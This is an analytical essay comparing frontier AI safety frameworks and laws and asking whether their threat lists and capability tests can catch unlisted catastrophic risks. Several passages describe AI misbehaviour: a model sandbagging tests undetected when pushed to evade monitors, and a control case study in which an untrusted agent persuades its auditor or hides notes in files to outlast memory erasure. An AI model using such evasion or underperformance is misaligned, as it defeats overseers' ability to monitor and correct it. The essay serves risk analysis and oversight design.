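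In the 2026 version, Meta also lowered the main standard for a high rating. Under the 2025 version, a model had to "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and the Center for AI Policy complained that "uniquely" was unclear. Now the model generally has to be a material factor, a standard that more models are likely to meet. Meta also replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" as the response to a Critical rating. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the first version, had already called the company's commitment "very high-level".

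### Legal definitions in California and Europe

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), better known as Senate Bill 53, defines a catastrophic risk partly by its outcome. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's model must contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition then limits the causes. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does at least one of the following:

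- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This outcome definition also relies on a list. The power grid accident would probably not count, despite its 1,200 deaths, because a model that makes errors is neither committing murder nor evading control. A cyberattack that a person directed with a model's advice might not count either, because the second entry requires the model to act without meaningful oversight.

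California's earlier proposal, Senate Bill 1047, did have a residual category, which covered other grave harms to public safety and security that were comparable in severity to the harms it named from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly called Senate Bill 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch", relying mainly on transparency. The new law can make a developer consider harms that the developer's framework leaves out, but it doesn't specify which tests to run.

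The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. It names four systemic risks that every developer signing its safety chapter must assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories must also list other risks that could stem from the model, considering risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and using information about incidents and near misses. They then decide which of these risks are systemic.

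The additional duty requires developers to search for risks, but it covers only those they identify as systemic, so it isn't a catch-all for every other risk. A signatory would have reason to consider the power grid accident as a risk to public safety, and would have to assess that risk if it judged it systemic. This could change what developers test, though much depends on how seriously they search.

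### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of rules. In it, OpenAI defines severe harm partly by deaths and financial losses, then says that the definition "currently addresses" four categories, the same four that the Code names.

OpenAI may have looked for other systemic risks and correctly found none, or it may not have looked very hard. It describes the experts and public bodies whose views it may consider, including the European Commission, but it doesn't list any risks it considered and rejected, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

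Lowering the bar for severe harm from thousands of deaths, as in the Preparedness Framework, to 50 also had little effect on the biological thresholds. The second of the three CBRN tiers has almost the same wording as the older framework's High threshold, and the third closely matches Critical. One might expect a lower threshold, since an attack that kills 60 people is generally easier than one that kills thousands. OpenAI could reply that the second tier already covers help with any known chemical or biological threat, whatever its scale.

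The mismatch is clearer for radiological weapons. OpenAI includes them in the CBRN category, but both higher tiers mention only biological and chemical threats. A radiological attack that killed 60 people would fit the definition of severe harm and the name of the category, but no tier describes the help that would make it possible. The category also covers CBRN "attacks or accidents", but the tiers describe only a model that helps someone create a threat or creates one itself.

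Loss of control is the main exception. OpenAI's definition closely follows California's wording and includes both evading a developer's controls and autonomous acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them. A model at the second tier can reliably evade many detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. The Preparedness Framework treats such abilities as research topics, so the wider list has led OpenAI to describe levels it previously lacked, though most are still exploratory.

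OpenAI also promises to document why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions this reasoning might no longer hold. This record could help with an omitted threat if OpenAI also wrote down the assumption that led it to omit the threat, but it commits to documenting its reasoning only for the risks it covers.

### Anthropic's demand for a strong argument

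Two of the thresholds in Anthropic's current policy are broad categories. The entry for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings requires sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely, but it doesn't specify a weapon or method. Anthropic thinks the most likely setting in the near term is a major AI company, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The power grid accident wouldn't count because it involves no sabotage.

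This category affects the kinds of evidence a developer needs. Anthropic expects the argument to rely at first on a model's lack of capability. As that becomes harder to show, capability tests alone would no longer be enough, and Anthropic would add evidence such as restrictions on what models can do inside the company, monitoring of their behaviour, and signs that they don't tend to deceive people.

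The automated R&D entry is worded much more broadly than it is tested, since the evaluations currently cover only AI research. They could therefore miss a model that fits the description by transforming weapons research without speeding up AI research.

A safety recommendation can cover more kinds of harm than the threshold that triggers it. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. When a model can help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the developer should argue that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause "catastrophic harm". Read literally, this includes harm from cyberattacks, because Anthropic doesn't limit it to chemical or biological harm. The wording may just be loose, since the recommendation for novel weapons does refer to the harm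 named in its threshold.

For automated R&D, Anthropic recommends three arguments:

- Users, even teams backed by leading states, won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm.
- The model won't significantly help malicious insiders to cause catastrophic harm, even those with the most access, including the chief executive.
- The models haven't been trained to have dangerous goals, or are otherwise unlikely to cause catastrophic harm autonomously.

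These correspond closely to the three kinds of actor in the table above, and none specifies how the harm would happen, so they are the closest thing to a top-down decomposition in current company policies. They still leave a gap for accidents, because a developer could satisfy the third by showing that a model has no dangerous goals, and that model could still make a catastrophic mistake.

A developer also does not have to make these arguments until a model or company crosses the threshold for automated R&D, so a short list still determines when the broad question arises. And Anthropic does not promise that it will make them regardless of what its competitors do.

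Anthropic's Risk Reports are a more regular opportunity to consider unlisted threats. For each threat a report covers, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards. It must then assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. An honest assessment of overall risk has to allow for threats that Anthropic hasn't identified, but the policy gives no method for doing so.

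Outside reviewers could point out a missing threat, but Anthropic doesn't explicitly ask them in the policy to look for omissions. It asks them whether the report contains enough information "to assess the identified risks", how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree with its key claims and how the company could reduce the risks further. The policy requires an outside review only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's oversight bodies, requests one, or when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated R&D threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

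### Whether a catch-all can bind anyone

The main objection to catch-alls is that they don't name a test. A developer that promises to act when a model passes a set of laboratory tasks can be embarrassed if a model passes and it does nothing. If it promises to deal with "any other catastrophic risk", it acts only when it's persuaded that such a risk exists, and it has a commercial interest in not being persuaded. Given the same evidence about models that run power grids, one company could commission a study, another could call the risk negligible, and both could claim to have kept the promise.

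One argument for naming capabilities is that they are easier to measure. The Frontier Model Forum says that capability thresholds measure risk less directly than thresholds defined by risk itself, but are more straightforward to assess. It considers them a "compelling compromise" for biological threats. Anthropic's own approach asks developers for a strong argument and leaves them free to choose their evidence, but Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

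Defenders of catch-alls can answer that fixed tests have weaknesses too. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and began requiring a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold. It explained that predefined tests "may miss emerging risks", could also be too cautious, and changed too often for its board to approve each one. A promise based on a fixed test is easy to enforce, but it may not protect against dangers the test wasn't designed to detect.

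A catch-all can also shift the burden of proof to the developer. Under a closed list, a developer can release a model without mentioning accidents. If it has to argue that the model won't cause mass deaths by any route, it must either give a reason to think accidents are unlikely or leave a visible gap in the argument. Outsiders can check a reason such as "power companies always keep a human operator in charge".

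Safety cases work only if somebody can reject a bad argument. Clymer and colleagues assume that a regulator or industry committee will assess the developer's safety case. They want assessors to publish guidelines in advance and turn them into hard standards where possible, because these are more objective. Auditors would keep checking the argument after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it. Anthropic similarly thinks its recommendations would work best if third parties decided which arguments were adequate.

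Such a system can use both tests and catch-alls. The developer would have to pass specific tests for known threats and make a reviewable argument about everything else. If it searched for other threats and found a serious one, it would write a test for it. Meta already does a version of this last step by holding periodic workshops to look for new outcomes and scenarios, and designing new assessments when it finds any.

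Under the current company policies, though, each developer largely judges its own arguments. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if the company relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' risks. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves deployment. The objection is largely right about these policies, mainly because no independent party can veto a developer's decision. The EU Code provides more of an outside check because signatories must report to the European Commission's AI Office.

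Anthropic ties a broad requirement to a definite consequence in one situation. If it is clearly ahead of its competitors in developing a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that "catastrophic risk is contained", or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. This is a real commitment even though it includes no test, but Anthropic decides both whether it is ahead and whether the argument is strong enough.

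## Whether tests on listed capabilities can cover unlisted threats

Google relies more openly than its competitors on tests for listed capabilities to judge a model's overall risk. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google runs a full assessment before first releasing a new frontier model to outside users, and it accepts the model's overall risk if the model reaches none of the framework's capability levels.

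The rule could be sound even if the list has gaps, as long as any model that could contribute substantially to any severe scenario, listed or not, would also reach at least one of the listed levels. Google's framework doesn't argue for this premise, but there is a reasonable argument for it.

### The argument from general capability

1. Dangerous abilities rise together with a model's general capability.
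2. Unlisted threats need at least as much capability as the least demanding listed threat.
3. This model is too weak for every listed threat.
4. Therefore, it is probably too weak for the unlisted ones as well.

Goemans and colleagues rely on this reasoning within cybersecurity when they propose testing the easiest attacks. Google's rule depends on it holding across fields as different as biology and manipulation.

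If the argument works, it gives a developer grounds for thinking that the unlisted risk is small, without having to name a single missing threat. It depends on three conditions:

- **Shared skills:** the abilities behind listed and unlisted threats overlap enough that a model weak in one is unlikely to be strong in another.
- **Order:** as models improve, they reach a listed threshold before they become capable of any unlisted catastrophe.
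- **Full ability:** the tests measure what a determined user could get out of the model, not just what it does when first asked.

The argument that tests on listed capabilities can cover unlisted threats depends mostly on the lowest listed threshold, because a model that has reached no threshold is below that one too. A developer can therefore strengthen the argument by adding a low threshold, even in a field it already tracks. Google's lower tier for CBRN weapons may have this effect.

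### When the argument succeeds and fails

Suppose capability is scored from 0 to 100, and a developer sets three thresholds: 60 for cyberattack, 70 for biological weapons and 80 for automated AI research. Its new model has a general capability of 45 and scores within 10 points of that on any particular task, so it reaches none of the thresholds.

The developer has never considered radiological weapons. Suppose a model needs a skill of 65 to give a small group useful help with one. This model's skill is at most 55, so it can't give that help, and the developer was right to call it safe in this respect even though the list omitted the threat.

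Now suppose the missing threat is a campaign of personalised false messages that starts runs on several large banks. Persuasive writing is easy for language models, so this requires a skill of only 35. The model's skill is at least 35, so it can run the campaign. The three test results are the same as before, but the developer's conclusion is now wrong.

Skills are equally closely related in both cases, but the argument fails in the second because the unlisted threat needs less capability than any listed one. A developer therefore needs both evidence that abilities rise together and a reason to think that unlisted threats are at least as demanding as the listed ones.

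The developers' methods of choosing threats give little reason to think that unlisted threats need more capability than listed ones. OpenAI dropped persuasion based on five criteria, none of which addresses how much capability a threat needs compared with those on the list. Google's method gives somewhat more reason, since Google looks for the domains where severe risks are most likely to arise, and easy routes to harm may be more likely than difficult ones. But likelihood also depends on what attackers want and what materials they can get.

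Accidents are a bigger problem for the argument. In the earlier power grid example, people die because the model isn't capable enough for the job, so a poor result on a hacking test doesn't make that accident less likely. A weak model might be safer because nobody would trust it with a power grid, but the developer would need evidence that power companies would act this way.

### How closely capabilities move together

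Most of the evidence on shared skills comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a July 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, which tests models from different developers in the same way. The snapshot included 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve of the study's benchmarks, which covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, following instructions and tasks that resemble paid professional work.

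Models that scored higher on one benchmark tended to score higher on each of the others. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks ranked the models identically. A single statistical factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks had in common. This is good evidence that a model's general level of capability predicts a lot about its performance on particular tasks.

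Zhu then withheld one benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks of professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation. That still leaves room for surprises, because the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the models' scores are spread), compared with about 1 for guessing the average score every time. If the errors followed a bell curve, about one model in six would beat its prediction by at least 0.47 standard deviations.

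Predicting unlisted threats is harder than the prediction Zhu tested. When Zhu withheld one benchmark of professional work, the other three were still available. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four at once would have been a stricter test. It would also have been closer to inferring a model's ability to manipulate people from its results in biology and cybersecurity. The twelve benchmarks mostly measure useful skills, so applying the result to dangerous skills requires assuming that they follow the same pattern.

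Some of the correlation exists because newer models are better at almost everything. When Zhu adjusted for release date, the main factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is large enough that the true drop could be zero. The adjusted figure is probably more relevant to a developer, which needs to know whether its new model is unusually strong in some area for its generation.

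Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024. It explained 64% among four models released from September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm it.

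Other studies find a similar pattern. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Like Zhu's, its data came from Artificial Analysis, so the two results are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses a different set of benchmarks and finds that the main component captures about half the variation. A second, much weaker component distinguishes models that are good at carrying out tasks with software but poor at vision and mathematics, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

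Some tasks don't fit the general pattern. In *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests models on video games, scores on *Super Mario Bros.* had almost no correlation with scores on language and coding benchmarks, and sometimes a slightly negative one. The game's scores may be erratic, or the game may depend on visual skills that the other benchmarks don't test. In the second case, a model's language and coding results would be weak evidence about dangers that depend on vision.

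### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the pattern. In what it calls the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

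The argument from general capability is much stronger in the deep world, where the same underlying ability drives performance across tasks, so a model too weak for the listed threats would also be too weak for the others. In the contingent world, benchmark scores rise together because developers work on the skills that those benchmarks measure. A dangerous skill that nobody worked on might lag far behind, which would be reassuring. But a developer could also train a dangerous skill unintentionally, for example by making a sales assistant more persuasive, and no listed test would show the improvement.

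Epoch AI thinks Claude's distinct profile is slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on coding, and without similar work on advanced mathematics, its models did not become exceptional at it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual to see whether the scores still follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in a model's training data, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual for it.

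### An uneven model: GPT-6 Astra

Benchmarks of useful skills are only indirect evidence about dangerous ones. OpenAI's tests of Astra measure dangerous capabilities more directly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places the model at Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, but below High in AI self-improvement. The table compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on some of the tests.

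| Field | Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Breaking into software like that in OpenAI's internal systems (22 challenges) | 1 | 10 |
| Cyber | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware (226 challenges) | 34 | 86 |
| Cyber | Working out how programs function without their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Biology | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble well (threshold 0.60) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
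| Biology | Predicting which animals' cells new coronaviruses can enter (threshold 0.75) | 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.45 |
| Biology | Predicting how changes to a human protein affect it (threshold 0.60) | 0.30 | 0.35 to 0.40 |

Astra was far better than its predecessor at cyberattacks, but only one of its three biological design scores improved clearly. Where the table gives a range, OpenAI also tested a version of Astra trained not to refuse requests. The tests use different scales, so improvements in the two fields can't be compared exactly, and OpenAI calls its thresholds for these biology tests preliminary. Still, anyone who had estimated Astra's cyber ability from its progress in biological design would have badly underestimated it. An ability that nobody was testing could have improved just as sharply.

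Results also differ within biology. Astra scored up to 63% on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, about twice the 31% that OpenAI uses to represent a strong expert. It scored at most 45% on questions about correcting errors in published laboratory procedures, below the expert level of 54%. Human experts' scores therefore aren't a reliable guide to which tasks a model will do well, which makes it harder to know which threats need the least capability.

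Astra was at least as good as Sol on most of the tests, so these results don't refute the argument from general capability. They do suggest that a developer needs a wide margin between a model's abilities and the thresholds. If a model is just below several thresholds, ordinary unevenness between its abilities could make an unlisted one dangerous. An unlisted ability would have to be exceptionally advanced to be dangerous in a model far below every threshold, unless the threat requires very little capability.

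Uneven capabilities also matter after a model's first release, when Google uses information such as general benchmark scores to decide whether a later version needs another full assessment. A version that had improved sharply in one narrow skill might show little change on those benchmarks. Google may also run lighter versions of its threat tests, which would help if the skill belonged to a listed threat.

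### Tests that understate a model's ability

If testers underestimate a model on the listed capabilities, they may also underestimate the unlisted threats it poses. For example, if a model's real cyber skill is 65 but testers measure 50, they will underestimate its general capability and may wrongly conclude that it can't do other dangerous tasks.

Refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra's raw score was 63%, well below OpenAI's threshold of 80%. OpenAI found that the model had refused many questions, and when it counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. This adjustment is deliberately cautious, since the model might not have known the answer to every question it refused. But a developer that used the raw score could have mistaken the model's unwillingness to answer for a lack of knowledge.

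A model could also perform badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this undetected in tests where the company pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI doesn't report that Astra does so without such pressure. But the finding makes a low score weaker evidence that a model this capable lacks an ability, especially if the developer has no other evidence of what the model can do.

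Even careful testers prepare a model for particular tasks. Google tries to give its models the software tools and computing time that people would probably use to carry out the threats it has identified. A different threat might require other tools, and the model could be much more capable with those than it was in the tests.

### What changes when a model crosses a threshold

The argument from general capability is reassuring only for models that are too weak to pose the listed threats. If dangerous abilities rise together, a model that crosses one threshold is more likely to be dangerous in other fields too, including those that the developer doesn't test.

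Suppose the developer in the earlier example builds a new model with a general capability of 75, and its skills still fall within 10 points of that. The model reaches the thresholds for cyberattack and biological weapons, and the developer adds strong safeguards against both. The list still omits radiological weapons. That omission is now dangerous, because the model's skill at them is at least 65, which is enough to help a small group.

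OpenAI's most capable models have already crossed capability thresholds. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity, and Astra later reached Critical. Once a model crosses a threshold in a field, its developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to cause the harm in that field. Goemans and colleagues describe two alternatives. The developer could argue that safeguards prevent the model from causing the harm (a control argument), or that the model would behave well even though it could cause the harm (a trustworthiness argument).

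Control arguments depend on which threats the safeguards address. To monitor Astra for misuse, OpenAI first uses a fast classifier to decide whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model examines the conversation more closely and can block a response. The classifier probably wouldn't flag a request for help with the bank-run campaign, because the request concerns none of these fields. Astra might still refuse under OpenAI's ordinary safety rules, which cover harms such as fraud and violence, but OpenAI's extra protection against catastrophic misuse wouldn't apply.

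Other safeguards are broader. OpenAI also monitors whether Astra's reasoning and actions go beyond what the user asked for, and it extended this monitoring to outside users after its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. The monitor could catch a model causing an unlisted kind of harm, but it runs alongside the model and may react too late. It would be less useful against someone who deliberately asked for the harm, since the model would be following instructions. Measures against theft of the weights also help with many threats at once, but only those that involve stolen weights.

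Google's policy has a similar limit. When a model reaches a level, Google judges whether safeguards have made the risk from that level acceptable. It says the framework's measures are limited to those needed for "the specific T/CCL", meaning the particular Tracked or Critical level. Google adds that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures, but the framework doesn't require it to reassess unlisted threats just because a model has crossed a threshold.

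A developer can still make a narrower argument from the thresholds that a model hasn't reached. Because Astra is below High in AI self-improvement, OpenAI could argue that Astra is probably also too weak for unlisted threats that would require even greater research ability. The argument wouldn't cover a threat that required only the skills Astra already has.

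## Whether missing threats can be found in advance

If tests can't rule out unlisted threats, a developer has to look for those threats directly. Critics who ask for a completeness argument assume that such a search can find them. Without a method that does, no developer could honestly give the reassurance these critics want. But if such methods exist, a developer that uses none of them should explain why.

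Whether a missing threat can be found in advance depends on why it is missing. If someone outside the company has already described it, the developer should be able to find it by reading and asking around. If nobody has described it, people may still be able to work it out from what they know about the model and where it will operate. But if the threat depends on something nobody knows yet, such as an ability that will first appear in a later model, no search today would find it, and the developer can only keep watching and try to limit the damage.

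### What twelve developers promised

Few frameworks commit the developer to any search for missing threats. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. A developer gets 0% if it doesn't mention a practice, 10% if it barely acknowledges it, 50% if it describes a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest standard. A firm promise scores higher than a phrase like "we may consider". One researcher first scored risk identification, and two others checked the scores for consistency.

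Nine of the twelve developers monitored two to four risk domains. No developer scored above 10% on finding unknown risks. Amazon and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, suggested that red teaming might turn up new risks, and Nvidia said it might test for "emerging risks", but none of the twelve described a process for discovering new categories of risk. Weaker developers could improve in most areas by copying stronger ones, but no developer was strong enough at finding unknown risks to serve as a model. A developer that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median.

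Developers also gave few reasons for leaving out risks they knew about. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% on this measure. OpenAI and Meta stood out for publishing the criteria a risk must meet, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither explained why the excluded risks don't meet them. For example, when OpenAI dropped persuasion, it didn't go through its criteria one by one.

These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, not what they do. Anthropic described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper, but Stelling and colleagues didn't count such papers because the work might have been a one-off experiment. A company would therefore score badly if it searched thoroughly without promising to, and could score well if it promised a search but did it poorly. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third overall, but that wouldn't explain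 why all twelve developers did so badly on unknown risks.

Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, before Anthropic rewrote it in February 2026. Their scores also predate the framework versions that Google and Meta published that April. Meta, for example, would probably score higher now because of its workshops on new outcomes.

### Promises to keep looking

OpenAI once promised much more in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, which included "Seeking out unknown-unknowns" as one of its five key elements. OpenAI (2023) called its list of tracked categories "almost certainly not exhaustive" and gave its Preparedness team the job of watching for new categories and arguing for their inclusion. The team would report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the board, normally every month. Any proposal to change the framework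 had to include the evidence for and against the change.

The beta also contained a short argument for completeness. OpenAI said it had tried to find the minimal set of "tripwires" required for "any catastrophic risk scenario we could reasonably envision". That is, every catastrophe it could imagine would require a model to be dangerous in at least one of its four tracked areas. Such a set could cover many threats without naming them, but only those OpenAI could imagine, which may be why it also promised to keep looking.

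Version 2 of the framework, from 2025, contains neither the dedicated search for unknown categories nor the tripwire argument. OpenAI noted in the change log that it had given safety drills a lower priority, but not that it had dropped the search. In his blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz warned readers not to rely on the change log because it was incomplete.

| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google, 2026 |
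|---|---|---|---|
| Who looks for new categories | The Preparedness team | No team named | No team named |
| How often | Continually, with monthly reports | Periodically; reviews the whole framework at least once a year | Continually; reviews the whole framework at least once a year |
| What follows a discovery | The team argues for a new category and leadership decides | OpenAI "may decide" to monitor the risk | Google updates its approach "as appropriate" |

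OpenAI kept part of its original promise, since it still assesses new risks and consults outside experts where appropriate. But the 2025 framework doesn't make anyone responsible for finding unknown categories or require a report on the search. In 2023 the board would have noticed if the monthly report stopped arriving. OpenAI may still search internally, and the rewrite that Constantin reported in August could restore the promise. The EU's Code of Practice also requires its signatories to look for other systemic risks.

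Google says in its current framework that it continues to assess whether severe risks may arise in other domains. It draws on sources such as evaluation results and information shared through industry forums for its yearly review. Evaluation results will probably help least with finding a new domain, because Google designs its main evaluations around the four it already has.

Google commits to more than OpenAI does in its 2025 text, because Google says it is still looking for missing threats. But it doesn't describe a method or promise to publish the domains it considered and rejected. If its list of thresholds stays the same next year, outsiders won't know whether Google searched thoroughly and found nothing or hardly searched.

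### Searching for failures of control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a more systematic way to search. Engineers already use it in aviation, rail, car-making and defence. Older methods such as failure modes and effects analysis mostly look for parts that break. STPA treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. It has four stages:

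1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the system that would cause a loss in bad enough conditions.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. It shows the instructions that people, teams and programs give, called control actions, and the feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller doesn't give it, gives it wrongly or in the wrong situation, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.
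4. They work out why each of these failures might happen. Causes include software faults, missing feedback, mistaken beliefs and pressure from managers.

Simon Mylius applied the method to AI in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). He analysed an AI agent that runs experiments for researchers inside an AI company. The agent can browse the web and read and change files containing secret code, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. The company fears that it will send the code to outsiders. Mylius took this situation from a safety case sketched by Korbak and colleagues. In that case, the safeguards are a weaker but trusted model that checks the agent's work, a human auditor who reviews anything suspicious, software that erases the agent's memory between tasks, and a safety team that can shut the agent down.

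Mylius picked four ways these controls could fail and traced each to possible causes:

- The safety team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because the research is urgent and security staff lack the authority to overrule research leaders.
- The software orders the agent's memory erased, but a bug leaves some of it intact and nothing checks that the order worked.
- The agent persuades the human auditor that a suspicious piece of work is harmless. The company doesn't rotate its auditors, so the agent has time to build a relationship with one of them.
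- The agent hides notes to itself in small changes to files it is allowed to edit, and reads them after its memory has gone.

A test of whether the agent can steal code would miss at least the first two, because they concern the company and its software more than the agent's abilities. Mylius concludes that the analysis exposed causes that the original safety case should address.

This is reasonable evidence that STPA can produce useful findings, but weaker evidence that it beats an unstructured search. Korbak and colleagues didn't mean their sketch to be exhaustive, and Mylius didn't compare his results with those of a second team given the same time but no method. He acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and that he chose his four examples as illustrations, not because they matter most. He also calls for a trial on a real system. His claim that high assurance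 is "impossible" without a systematic method therefore goes further than his example supports.

The starting point is a bigger limitation for someone worried about an incomplete list. Mylius assumed that somebody had already done the threat modelling and identified 18 hazards, and he analysed one of them. The six losses he lists all fall on the AI company: stolen intellectual property, lower productivity, a damaged reputation, financial loss, legal violations and disrupted operations. He notes that a full analysis might add losses to others, such as harm to national security. An analyst who started with only those six losses could follow every step correctly and never consider whether the system might kill members of the public.

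STPA is therefore better at finding missing threat models within a known category than at finding missing categories. Mylius suggests that STPA's results could also point to new risk domains, but he doesn't find one in his example.

Cost is probably not a good reason to avoid trying System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and knowing about them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement was made in hindsight and concerns service failures, not catastrophes. Still, the pilot's small size suggests that a large AI developer could afford a trial. Mylius proposes that a company give one or two people a single threat model, compare their findings with those from its existing methods, and record the cost.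 The comparison would show whether STPA adds anything.

### What each kind of search can find

STPA is only one of several methods, and they miss different things.

| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended red teaming | Surprising behaviour by a model that already exists | Harm that needs months, many users or real equipment |
| Risk taxonomies | Threats that somebody has already described | Threats that nobody has described |
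| Expert elicitation | Unpublished knowledge, and judgements of how likely a threat is | Threats outside the experts' fields, and blind spots they share |
| Risk modelling | Unnoticed steps between a hazard and a harm | Hazards that nobody put in the model |
| STPA | Failures of control, including human and organisational ones | Losses left off at the start, and controls missing from the diagram |
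| Incident monitoring | Threats that have begun to cause harm, even if nobody predicted them | Threats whose first visible effect is a catastrophe |

The earlier example, in which a model's errors in running a power grid kill 1,200 people, is a useful test because none of the three developers' lists has an entry for such an accident.

Red teaming would probably not reveal the danger of a model making errors while running a power grid. Testers could put a model in charge of a simulated grid, but only if they had already thought of grids, and they might record its errors as poor performance rather than as a danger. Many red-teaming exercises are also less open-ended than the name suggests. OpenAI, for example, now has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents from which they should be isolated. The models can look for any route,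 but OpenAI chose the outcomes in advance. The exercise is a good way to find unknown weaknesses in OpenAI's containment, but it isn't designed to discover new kinds of catastrophe.

A developer could find the grid accident in a taxonomy if somebody had written about a similar one. MIT's AI Risk Repository has more than 1,700 entries, many of them presumably minor or overlapping. At ten minutes each, one person could review them all in about 283 hours, or seven working weeks, and record why the developer excluded each risk or decided to study it further. This wouldn't properly assess any of the risks, but it would be little work for a company that trains frontier models, and it would make a published threat much harder to overlook.

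Expert elicitation depends on whom the developer invites. A grid engineer would probably raise the accident within an hour, while a room of biologists and AI researchers might never mention it. Touzet and colleagues recommend structured elicitation with calibration, which means checking how accurate the experts' estimates are, for example on questions with known answers. Calibration helps a developer decide how far to trust an expert's estimate of a threat, but it doesn't help find threats that no expert has named.

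Risk modelling could trace the path from the model's errors to the deaths, including the failure of backup power at hospitals. However, Touzet and colleagues find that published scenarios tend to cover one domain, such as cyberattack or biological weapons, and usually omit part of the path from hazard to harm. They also say that attempts to quantify AI risk depend more on what researchers can measure than on which scenarios matter most. Such modelling would tend to repeat the gaps in a short list.

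STPA would suit the accident well if someone applied it to the grid itself. An analyst who asked what happens when the model disconnects a power line too late, or not at all, would be led fairly directly to the risk of a blackout. But an AI developer may not know that a customer plans to use its model this way, and it can't diagram a system it doesn't know about. The power company might be better able to do the analysis.

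Incident monitoring can reveal a threat that nobody imagined in advance. The model might cause several small blackouts before a fatal one, which would warn the developer if it heard about them and recognised what they meant. Google's description of what it learns from monitoring after release specifically mentions incidents "relating to our frontier safety risk domains". Staff who sort reports by those four domains could file a small blackout as an ordinary product fault. OpenAI's 2023 plan to watch for misuse could also have missed the blackout, since nobody misused the model.

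The methods work better together, because each can supply what another lacks. Touzet and colleagues want developers to update their risk models with evaluations, incidents and red-team results. Stelling and colleagues found almost no sign of this in the frameworks, and every developer scored 10% or less for feeding red-team findings into its risk models. Without this step, a tester could notice something strange and never tell the people who could work out what harm it might lead to.

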